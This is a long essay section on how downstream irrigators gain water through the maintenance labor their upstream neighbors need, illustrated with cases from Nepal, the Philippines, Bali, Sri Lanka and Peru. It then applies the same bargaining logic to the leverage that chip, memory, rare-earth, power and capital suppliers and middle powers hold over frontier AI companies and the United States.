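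Araral's findings concern upkeep, so applying them to tail-enders' water supply requires a further inference. If head-enders expect a donor to rebuild a ruined canal in a few years, they have less to lose when tail-enders refuse to maintain it. They may even welcome some decay if it brings the next project sooner. The prospect of outside money could then weaken tail-enders' leverage long before construction starts.

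Rehabilitation is not always a sign of neglect, since even a well-kept structure may need replacing after a century. Nepal News' *Japan-funded ‘Chandra Nahar Irrigation Project’ completed in Saptari* (January 2026) reported that a Japanese grant of 2.3 billion yen had paid to repair 32 major facilities on a canal dating from 1927.

### Cement and complaints in Sagada

*Costly Barriers to Sustainable Institutions* (Allasiw, Tanaka and Mino, 2017) studies a shared canal in Sagada, in the mountains of northern Luzon in the Philippines, that waters 120 hectares of rice terraces. Government projects cemented 3.7 kilometers of the canal in 1990 and another 5.3 kilometers in 1999, then paid for typhoon repairs in 2012. The cement work and repairs cost about 19.7 million pesos in total, or roughly $394,000.

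The captain of the village of Aguid said maintenance used to take at least three to five days and now takes one or two. A farmer in Fidelisan, another village, said that water used to reach the last paddies even in summer, but that farmers in the upper villages "do not let the water flow to us anymore".

The two remarks, that less work is needed and that less water comes down, fit the leverage argument very well. But they are the recollections of two people, who may have had different years in mind. Cement should reduce leaks, so if the tail gets less water than before, upstream farmers must be taking considerably more or the source must have shrunk.

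The village elders were losing authority at the same time. They used to help schedule the canal work, warn people who stole water and set fines for repeat offenders. Farmers told the researchers that educated young people saw the elders' rituals as impractical, that the pigs needed for them had become expensive, and that new churches told their members to stay away. The elders' loss of authority could have made it easier to take a neighbor's water. The old workload was also modest, so saving two or three days a year probably wouldn't change anyone's bargaining position much unless head-enders already found the work hard to organize.

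The villagers knew how to withhold labor. One village once sent food instead of workers on cleaning day. The others got angry and left that village's part of the canal uncleaned, so its farmers had to come and clean it themselves. This was leverage, but it was used by villages that had done their share of the work against one that had not.

Asking farmers to pay part of a project's cost can also be hard on them. Allasiw and colleagues calculate that the expected contribution to one project in Sagada was about 12,190 pesos per household, equal to 38 days of labor and, depending on the village, between 37% and 47% of average household income. Contributions required to preserve mutual need can easily be too much for the poorest farmers.

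### When the men go abroad

On many canals, farmers' labor is replaced without any single decision. Young men leave to work in the Gulf, Malaysia, India or a Nepali city, and those who remain find other ways to maintain the canal.

For *Migration and Gender Dynamics of Irrigation Governance in Nepal* (2022), Meinzen-Dick, Pradhan and Zhang surveyed the leaders of 336 water users' associations by phone in June and July 2019 and studied ten canals and wells in more depth. Leaders of 264 associations said men had migrated away in the previous five years.

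| | Associations without recent male migration | Associations with recent male migration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both labor and cash for maintenance | 53% | 83% |
| Use contractors for maintenance | 14% | 33% |
| Women among those attending meetings | 39% | 51% |
| Women among those doing maintenance | 49% | 40% |
| Report households short of labor | 46% | 72% |
| Report that a labor shortage damaged the system | 0% | 5% |

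Migration and cash payments were still associated after Meinzen-Dick and colleagues accounted for each system's size, terrain, management and a few other features. Migration was associated with a 36-percentage-point higher chance that a system accepted cash as well as labor, and a 12-point higher chance that it used contractors. A single survey can't show which came first, or whether something else caused both. Good roads, for example, could make it easier for men to leave and for excavators to arrive.

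Few leaders said labor shortages had damaged their canals. But almost all of them were men reporting on their own associations, and many of the interviewers worked for the government's irrigation department, so the leaders had some reason to make things sound better than they were. The survey also didn't measure how head-enders and tail-enders divided the water, and tail-enders can get less even when a canal stays in good repair.

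In the case studies, terrain affects how easily families can replace men who have left. On the plains, they can often hire others from their own village or nearby, sometimes by mobile phone, and labor gangs also come in from other areas. Isolated hill villages have fewer men to hire, and their steep, narrow plots are hard to reach with machines. Migration should therefore weaken tail-enders' leverage on the plains, where cash and contractors replace the missing labor, and might strengthen it in the hills.

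Two of the canals illustrate the difference, although they show it in women's influence rather than tail-end water. Janakalyan, on the plains, charges members according to the land they own and hires contractors and machines for annual maintenance. Many women there see little reason to attend meetings, because water is fairly plentiful and they expect to get it anyway. At Kalleritar, in the hills, the headworks are 11 kilometers from the main village. Women there asked to do maintenance themselves instead of paying a fine for not sending a man, and the association agreed. Women now hold seven of the 15 seats on its executive committee, including vice chairperson and treasurer.

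Women seem to have gained a voice at meetings mostly because the men were gone. In the national survey, women made up a larger share of those attending and speaking at meetings in systems where men had migrated. But after adjusting for other features of the systems, they did no larger a share of the maintenance. The women of Kalleritar may have earned their seats with their labor, but the village also has a women's cooperative, which may have given them more confidence to speak up.

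Farmers on the Raj Kulo, the Argali canal that Martin and Yoder studied in the 1980s, also changed their rules without much migration. Women began patrolling and cleaning the canal in 1993, a year after the government required women on the executive committee. Before that, villagers had believed that a woman in the canal would pollute the water flowing past a goddess's shrine, so the new rule had women clean only the stretches below the shrine. As a sign of support, the other farmers exempt women without a husband or son from labor, so these women presumably have no leverage from maintenance.

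### Does a fee buy as much water as a day's work?

Governments and donors generally favor fees. The Asian Development Bank's *Community Irrigation Project* concludes that fees are important for keeping money ready for emergency repairs in Nepal, but should fit the custom of contributing cash, goods and labor. In March and April 2026, the Koshi Province government surveyed the canals of a program that aims for at least 80% of water users' associations to run maintenance funds paid for by fees.

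Tail-enders who refuse to pay withhold something useful, as do those who refuse to work, but head-enders can replace each unpaid rupee with one of their own. Labor gives tail-enders more leverage than money if head-enders must give up more to replace a day of work than a tail-ender gives up by doing it.

In the bargaining example, suppose a contractor now does the whole year's maintenance for 100, with head-enders paying 60 and tail-enders 40. If the tail-enders refuse, the head-enders can pay the other 40 themselves and keep all the water. Each unit of water is worth 0.5 to the head-enders, so they would give up at most 80 units for the tail-enders' contribution of 40. The tail-enders need more than 40 units to make the fee worthwhile. Under Nash's rule, they get the midpoint, 60 units, compared with 140 when they contributed 40 days of work that would have cost 3 a day to replace.

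In this example, the fee costs the tail-enders as much as the work did but gets them less than half as much water. They get the same amount of water as 40 days of work would bring if hired labor cost 1 a day. This result depends on head-enders having cash when the contractor needs paying. If they are short, the tail-enders' 40 may be much harder to replace, and families who receive money from relatives abroad could gain leverage over head-enders who don't.

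Head-enders who may need tail-enders' emergency labor have a reason not to cheat in the meantime, but tail-enders can't withhold a fee they already paid in the spring. They would be in a stronger position if they paid after the harvest, once they knew how much water had reached them. The association would then need savings or credit to cover repairs until they paid.

Fees might make it easier for tail-enders to act together if one person collects for a whole village. *Irrigation management in Nepal* (Fanaian, KC and Kaini) describes modernized canals in western Nepal where traditional village heads collect the water tariff, settle disputes and tell farmers when their water will come. A village head at the tail could withhold the whole village's payment, which is easier than persuading every household to join a strike. But a head who only passes the money on has little bargaining power, and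 not every head sits on the water users' association. Their authority is also slowly eroding as formal procedures spread.

Letting households contribute either cash or labor can also divide downstream irrigators. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues found that wealthier women often used money from migrant relatives to hire workers in their place, while poorer families had trouble hiring anyone. The wealthier households might then care more about keeping the fee low than about joining a strike.

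### What permanent works do for farmers

The old Rajapur system took an enormous amount of dangerous and unpleasant work, including standing in a river in December, and much of it fell on people with little or no land, so farmers were not necessarily better off under it. A levy based on land charges larger landowners more. The former water minister Dipak Gyawali told Gill that a laborer could earn around 300 rupees a day elsewhere, so a levy of a few hundred rupees per bigha costs a small farmer perhaps a day or two of wages.

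Permanent works can also bring water to more land and more crops. On Rajapur, the government evaluation reports that rice yields rose from 2.1 to 2.4 tonnes per hectare to about 3, and that the land produced nearly twice as many crops a year. Better seed and fertilizer may explain part of this, and the evaluation's figures are inconsistent, but fairer sharing alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gain. If the project increased the total water supply enough, a farmer at the tail of the canal could have harvested more even with a smaller share of the water.

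Flood protection may matter more to some farmers than the division of the water, though it has no equivalent in the bargaining example. The Karnali regularly destroyed fields on Rajapur before the project built embankments. Replacing the brushwood dams also spared the forests that farmers had been cutting for repairs.

The World Bank (2019) reports that a project to modernize farmer-managed canals in Nepal also improved roads and bridges, giving people easier access to clinics, schools and markets. But the same roads can make tail-enders' labor easier to replace.

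Whether a tail-end household gains overall depends on how much water it loses. On the Thulo Kulo in the early 1980s, the average household owed about 20 days of work a year. If permanent works had replaced this with a fee worth two days' wages, the household would have gained overall unless the water it lost was worth more than the other 18 days' wages. A slightly lower flow in a wet August would cost much less than that, but a failed rice crop would cost far more.

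## Canals where upstream farmers share for other reasons

Some upstream farmers leave water for their downstream neighbors even though they hardly need those neighbors' labor. If this is common, plentiful water at the tail of a canal isn't enough to show that the farmers there have leverage through maintenance.

### Bali: planting together to control pests

Rats, insects and plant diseases spread easily between rice fields as long as some fields have a crop. If all the farmers in a large enough area harvest together and then leave their fields empty, the pests lose their habitat. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports that Balinese farmers lose about 1% of the crop to pests when they harvest together, and can lose more than 50% when rice grows continuously. But rice needs the most water at planting time, when farmers soak their dry fields, so if everyone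 plants together, the farmers downstream may run short.

Lansing and Miller model this choice as a game between an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer, who each pick one of two planting dates. An undamaged harvest is worth 1. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes all the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses δ from the shortage. If they plant on different dates, both get enough water, but pests move between their fields and each farmer loses ρ.

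| | Upstream farmer's harvest | Downstream farmer's harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same date | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Different dates | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ |

The upstream farmer always prefers that both plant on the same date. The downstream farmer agrees if ρ is at least as large as δ, because he would then lose at least as much to pests as to the water shortage. The two then plant together without the upstream farmer needing to give up any water.

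If δ is larger than ρ, the downstream farmer would rather plant on a different date, so the upstream farmer may have to offer him water to change his mind. Suppose the upstream farmer passes on enough water to take a fraction α of the loss himself. Planting together then costs him αδ and costs the downstream farmer (1 − α)δ. Both prefer this to planting on different dates, or are at least indifferent, if

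αδ ≤ ρ and (1 − α)δ ≤ ρ.

Adding the two conditions gives δ ≤ 2ρ, so a deal is possible only if the pest loss (ρ) is at least half the water loss (δ). In any such deal, the upstream farmer has to take at least 1 − ρ/δ of the water loss.

For example, let δ be 0.6 and ρ be 0.4. Without a deal, the downstream farmer harvests 0.4 if both farmers plant on the same date and 0.6 if they plant on different dates. The upstream farmer can raise the downstream farmer's same-date harvest to 0.6 by giving up water worth 0.2. He then keeps 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 he would get if they planted on different dates.

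The downstream farmer has leverage here because he can withhold his cooperation on planting dates, much as a tail-ender in Nepal can withhold labor. But his leverage shrinks if pests become more destructive, because both farmers then have more to fear from them and his threat to plant on a different date becomes less credible. If ρ rises to 0.5, the upstream farmer needs to give up only 0.1, and at 0.6 he needs to give up nothing.

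The order of planting also matters when the two farmers want different things. If the downstream farmer has to plant first, the upstream farmer can plant on the same date and keep the water. If neither knows the other's choice, the only equilibrium without a deal is for each to choose a date at random. Their expected total harvest in the example is 1.3, compared with 1.4 if they plant together. Worse pests could therefore raise the total harvest by leading the farmers to coordinate, although the downstream farmer's expected harvest would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

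When both farmers want to plant together, they still need a way to choose the date. In Bali, a network of water temples helps farmers do this. They belong to associations called *subaks*, and representatives of the ten subaks below the Manuaba weir meet once a year at a temple to agree on a planting schedule. The temple doesn't need to enforce the schedule if everybody gains from it.

In 1998, researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Within each subak, farmers at the upstream end worried about both roughly equally, while those in the middle and downstream worried almost exclusively about water. The contrast was clearer among six subaks that formed upstream-downstream pairs, where farmers in the upstream subaks worried more about pests and those in the downstream subaks worried more about water.

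These answers fit the game, and may understate the fear of pests, since coordinated planting was already keeping pests down. They don't show that upstream farmers gave up water because of that fear. Videotapes of monthly meetings come closer to showing this. Upstream subak heads were more willing to coordinate planting when they expected pests, and subaks coordinated more in years with heavy pest damage. But Lansing and Miller did not measure how much water the upstream subaks gave up in return.

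Balinese farmers have cooperated in this way for centuries, with a serious interruption in the 1970s and 1980s. The government required farmers to grow new rice varieties two or three times a year, and the farmers abandoned the temple schedules. Pest losses approached 100% in some areas. Officials tried resistant varieties, which could have replaced coordinated planting and removed the downstream farmers' leverage. But a variety that resisted one insect was vulnerable to a virus, and the next resisted the virus but was vulnerable to a fungus. Farmers pressed for a return to coordinated schedules, and the government eventually supported the temples.

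The need for maintenance labor probably explains little of why farmers who use different weirs share water. The Bayad weir, a few kilometers upstream of Manuaba, serves its own 100 hectares, so its farmers presumably need little help from those at Manuaba to maintain it. Farmers within the same subak share canals and may well need each other's labor too.

### Gal Oya: more water for the tail without more leverage

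The Gal Oya scheme in southeastern Sri Lanka gets its water from a large government reservoir. Head-enders don't have to rebuild a brush diversion every year, so they need little labor from tail-enders. By the leverage argument, the tail should be dry, and for decades it was. Svendsen and Wijayaratne (1982), in *The Spatial Distribution of Irrigation Water and Yields on the Gal Oya*, found plenty of water at the head of the Left Bank, the scheme's largest division, while some areas at the tail effectively relied on rain.

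In 1981, young organizers from a program run by a Sri Lankan research institute and Cornell University moved into the villages. They helped the 10 to 20 farmers on each field channel, the small canal that supplies their fields, form a group. Uphoff and Wijayaratna's *Demonstrated Benefits from Social Capital* describes that season, when the reservoir was only a quarter full. The groups cleaned their channels, some of which nobody had cleaned for 20 years, and began taking turns with the water. Once their own fields had enough, they usually let the rest go to farmers farther downstream. Uphoff and Wijayaratna estimate that the groups gave away about a sixth of their allocated water. Some of it went from Sinhalese farmers to Tamil farmers, while tension between Sinhalese and Tamils was rising across the country.

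No change in the reservoir had made tail-enders' labor more valuable. Uphoff and Wijayaratna, who helped lead the program, had planned it mainly around incentives and were surprised by how much farmers' ideals mattered. The organizers revived *shramadana*, a tradition of donating labor for the common good, and farmers who already believed in fairness persuaded others to act on it. The norms at Gal Oya helped tail-enders, unlike the norm that kept Punjabi tail-enders investing in an irrigation game to the head-enders' benefit.

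Head-enders probably did not need tail-enders' labor to clean the channels. A silted channel keeps more water near its upper end, so some head-enders had deliberately left their channels dirty. In *Water-User Organizations in Irrigation Water Management in the Gal Oya Left Bank*, Razaak and Perera (1995) also found that head-enders skipped the work because they got enough water without it. On these channels, tail-enders were the ones who depended more on the other group's labor.

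Head-enders may have depended on the government instead. The Irrigation Department was repairing the system with American and Sri Lankan money. Some farmers told Razaak and Perera that they worked together mainly to impress officials and get their own channels repaired sooner. They cooperated less once the repairs were finished. If this motive was widespread, the department had leverage over head-enders, and tail-enders benefited from it.

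Head-enders also got something from their neighbors. Before the groups formed, farmers spent nights in their fields guarding water or taking it from others, and one of the first benefits they reported was being able to sleep at night. Much of the water head-enders gave away was surplus, so even a fairly weak norm could have been enough to make them share it. But some also took on extra cleaning and risked a shortage later in the season.

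The sharing seems to have weakened as the program wound down, although the evidence is mixed. Razaak and Perera found that the groups were at their best in 1983 and 1984 and then declined. The share of groups taking turns with water rose from 28% in the 1981 dry season to 78% in 1983, then fell to 51% in 1985. Water was more plentiful in 1985, so farmers had less need for turns. But organizers also kept leaving for permanent jobs, and groups that relied on them struggled. In 1987, 70 of 100 groups still said that at least half their members closed their outlets after getting enough water, though the groups were rating themselves and may have been generous.

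Uphoff and Wijayaratna describe a more encouraging case from 1997, more than a decade after the program ended. The Irrigation Department announced that the reservoir held too little water for a rice crop. Farmers' representatives objected, and after several meetings the department promised the Left Bank about a foot of water per acre, less than a third of the usual amount. The farmers' organizations decided to divide it equally across the whole Left Bank, even though keeping the water near the head would have been safer for the farmers there.

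The harvest was good, but rainfall was about 35% above average and the department released about 65% more water than it had promised. The claim that farmers cultivated the entire Left Bank also relies on interviews with the farmers themselves. The decision to share is better evidence than the harvest, because the organizations made it when they expected a severe shortage. Head-enders may still have needed tail-enders politically, since officials would presumably find it harder to refuse water to the whole Left Bank than to part of it.

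### Huaynacotas: families with land at both ends

Water is extremely scarce in Huaynacotas, a village of about 1,000 people in Peru's southern highlands. Two springs supply its fields, and a full round of watering takes two to three months. The main crops get water at most twice before the rains arrive. Yet Trawick (2001) reports in *Successfully Governing the Commons* that theft is rare, and attributes this largely to rules that make cheating easy to see.

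The water moves through the village's fields in a fixed order, starting with the lowest plot in each area and working upward, no matter who owns the land or what grows there. Every farmer fills the terraces to the same depth, using earth ridges of a standard height, and normally can't top them up later. Neighboring plots get water on the same day, so the next farmers in line are often nearby and watching.

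These rules also give people a reason to save water. If a day has three turns of three hours each, a farmer who steals one turn delays everyone after him by a third of a day. If farmers waste less, the round finishes sooner and everyone's next turn comes earlier. Irrigating new land would use up the savings, so the village normally forbids it.

In Huaynacotas, most families have several small plots scattered along the canals, so they are both head-enders and tail-enders. A family that takes too much water in one place may delay its own turn in another. The water still reaches some fields first, but no fixed group of people gets the advantage, so sharing there is not really a case of head-enders being generous to tail-enders.

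Families also need each other's labor to maintain the unlined canals, and everyone has to contribute in proportion to how much irrigated land they own. This could help explain why larger landowners accept the rules. Trawick also studied two other communities in the valley, where water officials allocated turns by social rank or by crop, and found that theft and favoritism were common. He did not measure how much maintenance labor those communities needed, but if they needed as much, that need wasn't enough to make people share fairly.

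Seeing a theft doesn't stop it unless somebody can punish the thief. In Huaynacotas, a farmer caught stealing can lose a turn, or lose the water for a field for the rest of the year. One fairly wealthy man nevertheless took water out of turn for several years, and he and his sons threatened anyone who tried to punish them. Everybody knew about the thefts, and the other villagers shunned the family, who eventually sold their land and moved to the city. Shunning works only on people who need their neighbors, but they may need them for things other than canal work.

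Villagers trace their system to the Incas, a claim Trawick does not examine. The sharing has survived a long drought. About 20 years before Trawick wrote, the village stopped irrigating its highest fields so that the rest could get water often enough. Almost everyone owned land in those high fields and therefore gave something up.

The evidence that the rules work comes mainly from Trawick's observations and interviews, since the village keeps no records of theft. Flow readings like those Martin and Yoder took on the Thulo Kulo could at least show whether fields got their proper shares, though Trawick argues that such measurements couldn't prove the system effective.

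Trawick cites one comparison from Corporaque, a village in a nearby valley that uses a fixed order when water is scarce and a flexible one when it is plentiful. In one month of a dry year, 291 people irrigated under the fixed order. In the same month of the following, wetter year, 205 did so under the flexible order. Some of the difference may be because people took longer turns when they had more water.

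### What this means for the labor argument

Head-enders can have other reasons to share water besides needing tail-enders' labor. This is consistent with Ostrom and Gardner's argument, which requires only that the need for labor leads to sharing. On a canal like the Thulo Kulo, though, the notched weir and the fines might keep water flowing to the tail even if the need for labor disappeared. At Gal Oya, tail-enders below a permanent dam got more water without gaining any leverage from maintenance, but this took years of work by outside organizers, and some of the cooperation faded as the organizers left.

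## What countries and companies behind the AI frontier supply to its leaders

Head-enders have an advantage over other irrigators because of the slope of the land. In artificial intelligence, a few companies have a similar advantage because they build the most capable systems first and decide who else may use them. Most of these frontier leaders are American. The United States is also a leader as a state, and it controls exports of the chips that AI runs on. Followers are the companies, states and people who lack such systems but are affected by what the leaders do. If Ostrom and Gardner's argument also applies to AI, leaders will make concessions to followers whose contributions they need and can't easily replace.

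Followers want access to models and chips, and a share of the gains, such as profits, tax revenue and local data centers. Many also want leaders to restrain risky development, for example by delaying a system that fails a safety test. A leader can give access and gains to one country and deny them to another, as upstream irrigators can with water. Restraint is harder to bargain for because it protects everyone, including countries that gave nothing in return.

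### Machines, chips and memory

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those the American company Nvidia designs for AI. These AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

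Each of these inputs is useless without the others. ASML could therefore stop new advanced chip plants by itself, no matter how much memory South Korea delivered, while tail-end irrigators have leverage only as a group.

But ASML and the Dutch government would suffer badly if they tried. ASML's best machines use a light source made by its subsidiary in San Diego, and the American government could block its export. TSMC's largest customers are American, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Each of these suppliers could do enough damage alone, so they would need allies mainly for protection from retaliation.

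So far, lithography has given leverage to the United States, an AI leader. Since 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China.

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, said in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that it expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027. The agency's November outlook also lists shortages of power equipment and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

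*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the April findings, gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. It adds that manufacturers are cautious about building new factories. Their caution prolongs the shortage, and they can charge more while it lasts. But a company that sells to the highest bidder gets only a higher price. To use scarcity as leverage over how AI companies behave, it would have to turn down a buyer willing to pay.

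### Electricity, money, customers and safety

Data centers could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double the current level, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large "AI factories" alone have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. According to Asianet Newsable, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

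A country with spare power and quick permits can offer leading AI companies a place to build data centers. Many other countries can too, so a company can make them compete until it starts building. After that, the company can't move the data center, and the host country controls its grid connection. A host that exploited this would probably struggle to attract a second project.

Capital is the easiest input to replace if only one investor withholds it. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. It says this is too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. State funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but either company could look for the same money elsewhere. Investors as a whole could slow the build-out, though they are more likely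 to do so because they fear losses than because they want safer AI.

Customers may have more influence over conduct. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A company that refuses can ultimately lose a large market, and customers don't need to organize a boycott because one law covers 27 countries. The threat weakens if Europeans need the models more than the companies need European revenue.

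Researchers also matter to the AI leaders, but researchers usually accept job offers individually, and few governments can stop them. The leverage of workers in general is a separate question.

Followers can also offer to cooperate on safety. They can report incidents involving a leader's models, but a country that withheld those reports would leave its own people exposed to the same faults. They can promise not to race, but that promise means little from a country that couldn't compete anyway. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that insight into new models' strengths and weaknesses is mainly confined to the frontier labs. Followers therefore probably depend on leaders for safety information more than leaders depend on them.

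The replacement times below are rough judgments about how long an American leader would need to manage without the foreign supplier.

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Time to replace | Can suppliers withhold it together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Probably a decade or more | One company is enough |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Several years, partly under way | One company is enough |
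| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Several years | Two companies would have to agree |
| Refined rare earths | China | Several years or more | Yes, by government license |
| Turbines and transformers | Several countries | Several years | Unlikely, and some makers are American |
| Sites and electricity | Many countries | As long as it takes to connect another site | Unlikely, because hosts compete |
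| Capital | Gulf states and investors worldwide | Months, if only one withdraws | Unlikely |
| Customers | Europe and other large markets | Years for a market of Europe's size | Yes, by law |

### China withholds rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The Chinese government can therefore withhold nearly the whole supply by itself, while a crowd of tail-enders finds it difficult to withhold their labor together.

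In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Magnets made with these metals ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for about a week in May. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. In June the two governments backed down. China agreed to approve licenses faster, and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

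In July, Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip whose export it had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets.

A second round began in late September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China then announced much broader controls in October. They added five elements and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. China would also review case by case any exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

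When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

China's gains are smaller than this list of concessions suggests. The United States had imposed the software restrictions during the dispute, so lifting them only restored what China had before. Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the H20. The ownership rule is better evidence of leverage, because Washington adopted it before the October controls and gave it up afterward. But the October deal also covered fentanyl and soybeans, so nobody can say how much China gained from the rare earths alone.

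China gave up its newest threat for a year but kept the April licensing requirements, which had already stopped production at a car plant.

On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, to January 10, 2027, a day before the suspension was due to lapse. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as preserving part of the earlier deal. Two weeks later, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), China extended a separate suspension of controls on minerals sold to the United States until January 27. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) lists gallium, germanium and antimony among the minerals covered, all of which have uses in electronics.

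Global Rift reads the short extension as a reminder of who controls the supply. It may also reflect the diplomatic calendar. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes both governments as formalizing a longer truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. In either case, if China renews the pause every two months, it can repeat the threat of export curbs each time.

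The controls also prompted a search for substitutes. In July 2025 the American mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would become its largest shareholder, help it build a second magnet plant and guarantee it a minimum price for ten years. The company expected to start commissioning the plant in 2028. The guaranteed price matters because China could otherwise sell cheaply and put the new producer out of business. Irrigators who build a concrete weir don't face the same risk, because the weir keeps working even if wages fall.

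Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese rare earths will be slow. After China cut off shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for mining and processing elsewhere, but its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell only from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade or so. China also dominates refining for 19 of 20 energy-related strategic minerals, according to Energymagz's summary of the IEA's 2025 outlook. China has therefore kept its leverage through a year and a half of using it, although using it has probably shortened how long it will last.

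Rare earths matter more to carmakers and arms manufacturers than to AI companies. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have hit minerals for advanced power electronics and batteries that smooth swings in data centers' power use. But China's threat swayed the American government largely through industries unrelated to AI, and the concessions China won included access to AI chips. Countries can therefore find leverage over AI outside the AI supply chain, though none of the American concessions limited how American companies develop AI.

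### Chip plants and power stations as permanent headworks

A domestic chip plant can do for a leader what permanent headworks do for head-enders, and a government often pays part of the cost.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from its data centers and pays 20 a year for an imported part they need (the numbers are made up). It could build a plant for 60 and make the part itself at the same yearly cost, but construction takes four years. If the supplier cuts it off before it has started building, the company loses 80 a year for four years and still has to pay 60 for the plant, a total of 380. Ignoring interest, the company should build early if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 60/380, or about 16%. If its government covers 45 of the 60, the threshold falls to 15/335, or about 4.5%.

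A supplier in this position can win a large concession from a surprised customer, but not for long. With four years' warning, the company will not give up much more than 60, the cost of the plant, no matter how badly a sudden cutoff would have hurt it. A supplier that never threatens anyone may keep its customer dependent for decades, but it will get only the market price.

Taiwan is already facing this problem. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, and in 2025 it said about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips would eventually be there. That October, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. At the time, chips from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the plant had replaced Taiwan's role in making the chips but not in packaging them. Similarly, Raj Kulo farmers still had to rebuild an intake every year after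 a pipe was laid through the landslide zone.

Taiwan's government seems to understand what it could lose. In October 2025 its vice premier said Taiwan would not agree to an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries. Tail-enders can rarely veto a weir, but Taiwan can at least slow the shift of chip production to the United States, because most of the engineers who know how to run such plants are Taiwanese.

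Captive power stations, which a data center builds for its own use, are a less complete substitute. The IEA calculates that a data center that runs on its own gas power must build 30–70% more capacity than it needs, because its load swings widely and its power must not fail. Of the 70 gigawatts of onsite power that developers have proposed, only 5.6 are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects about 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

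These power stations also make developers dependent on turbine makers. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the main makers of large gas turbines are American, German and Japanese. A developer who avoids a three-year wait for a grid connection may have to wait five years for a turbine. But a turbine runs for decades, so its maker has much less leverage after delivery, apart from spare parts and repairs. The same is true of lithography machines. Memory makers keep more leverage because every new data center needs more memory, much as a brush diversion needs rebuilding every year.

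### Can middle powers use their leverage?

Middle powers, such as Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, are countries that have considerable wealth or influence but are much weaker than the United States and China. Governments and research institutes disagree about how much these countries can win from AI leaders.

The optimists' case depends on middle powers acting together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they must do so, because countries excluded from negotiations become their victims. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can preserve real choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds them increasingly aware that they need to cooperate and says Britain should help.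 The institute's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) uses past cyber crises to argue that they are stronger when they cooperate.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has proposed a more specific bargain in his essay *Alliance Engine*. According to Caffarra's critical summary in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Leicht thinks Europe has the data and industrial expertise to apply AI in factories but lacks frontier models, so it should combine its strengths with those of American labs.

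Economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would make Europe more dependent. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she also attacks *Europe 2031*, a scenario that warns Europe could be sidelined without access to frontier models. She objects that the scenario would have Europe accept almost any terms for that access, including energy and permitting incentives for the companies that run the largest data centers.

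Whether Leicht or Caffarra is right may depend on how often the labs need European help. If a lab can learn what it needs from a factory's records and then sell the result everywhere, Europe gets one payment and loses its leverage. But if every new product line needs German engineers to collect data and correct mistakes, European companies can bargain again each year. A contract that let factories keep their data and change suppliers would help in either case.

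A middle power must also work out whom to bargain with. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms are writing the rules of AI, and Segal writes that the labs increasingly rival states in power and reach. A middle power could therefore win a promise from Washington that a company has no duty to keep. This difficulty isn't fatal, because companies need export licenses, visas and permits, and the governments that issue them can make keeping the promise a condition.

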